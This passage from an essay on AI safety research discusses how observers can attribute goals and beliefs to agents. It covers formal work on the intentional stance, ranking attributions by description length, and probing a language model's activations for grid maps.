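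In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the mouse's cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the observer records only the outcome, random movement and pursuit of the black hole are equally good. But if the observer also records the route, a mouse that always goes left can look as if it has a goal. In another example, two mice react to each other. A standard analysis treats one agent's choices as independent of what others decide, and dropping that assumption quickly makes the calculation intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents, without assuming that the agents have internal goals.

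The examples show that the answer depends on the model, but not that it is vague once the model is fixed. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) takes Dennett's starting point and makes it mathematical. It supposes that an observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer may then attribute to the system any combination of a believed environment and a success condition for which the system's behaviour maximises the chance of succeeding at least once. Including beliefs widens the choice further, because the agent that stops at (7,3) might want to be in any other cell and wrongly believe that it has arrived.

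They prove that for every deterministic system, some attribution makes its behaviour the only optimal one. There is always a trivial case, in which the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. They regard having many permissible attributions as a strength, because it captures the choice an observer really has. But they concede that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better or more natural.

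A stated description language could supply that ranking. The trivial attribution has to spell out the whole policy, so for a complicated agent it will be long in most languages, while "wants the cell at (7,3)" stays short. The ranking is relative to the language, but even observers who prefer another language can check that the column is 16 bits shorter than the cell in the 16-symbol language. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a similar approach to beliefs. Given a physical system and a stated decision problem, one can in principle check whether the system's internal states work as beliefs about that problem and whether it acts optimally on them. The check can fail, so the attribution is testable even though the observer chose the problem.

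This is probably the better position, and Rajcic and Søgaard hold a similar view. They accept measures of goal-directedness as useful tools if researchers make the assumptions prominent and keep to suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is about how much to expect from such measures. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure in AI systems, because the safety of an agent depends on both. A relative measure is precise enough, but two careful observers can still report different goals for the same agent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes the middle view that there may be no fact about which of several similar belief attributions is the real one, but that this limits how specific an attribution can be and does not make it meaningless.

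### Evidence from inside the agent

All of these arguments use only behaviour as evidence. Two goals in the same behaviour class might still leave different traces inside the agent, and how the agent represents its surroundings might suggest which language to use.

Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the type of each grid cell from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations as it moved through their grids. A non-linear probe classified up to 75.7% of cells correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two cells off. It was much worse at finding walls. The researchers treated the decoded map as the model's beliefs and checked whether each move was a best move on that map. On average, 82.5% of moves were, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. The researchers infer that many errors came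 from an imprecise map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The second figure needs a baseline, because two of the four moves are often equally good and a random mistake would fit a wrong map fairly often. The real grid also explained the moves slightly better overall, at about 87%. The model's choices shifted only when the researchers directly changed the activations in every layer at once, so there is little evidence yet that the decoded map causes the moves.

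The model in the study was given its goal, so the study does not directly test goal attribution. But the method could inform the choice of language. If probes could read the column number from an agent's activations but not the row, an observer would have a reason to include columns in the feature dictionary and leave out single cells. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues plan to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. The candidate goals would then be defined in terms of the agent's own variables rather than the observer's.

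One difficulty is that an agent's internal variables may not match its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A dictionary built from its internal states would contain "yellow" but not "cheese", and would correctly predict that the mouse goes after a lemon. Whether the mouse wants cheese would depend partly on the world in which it learned.

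Probes also bring back the original problem. On the grids where the non-linear probe got 75.7% of cells right, a linear probe reading the same activations got 39.1%. A probe might be powerful enough to compute a property that the model never uses, or too weak to find one that it does use. The observer therefore has to decide how much computation a probe may do before its output stops counting as something the agent represents, and that limit determines which words enter the dictionary.
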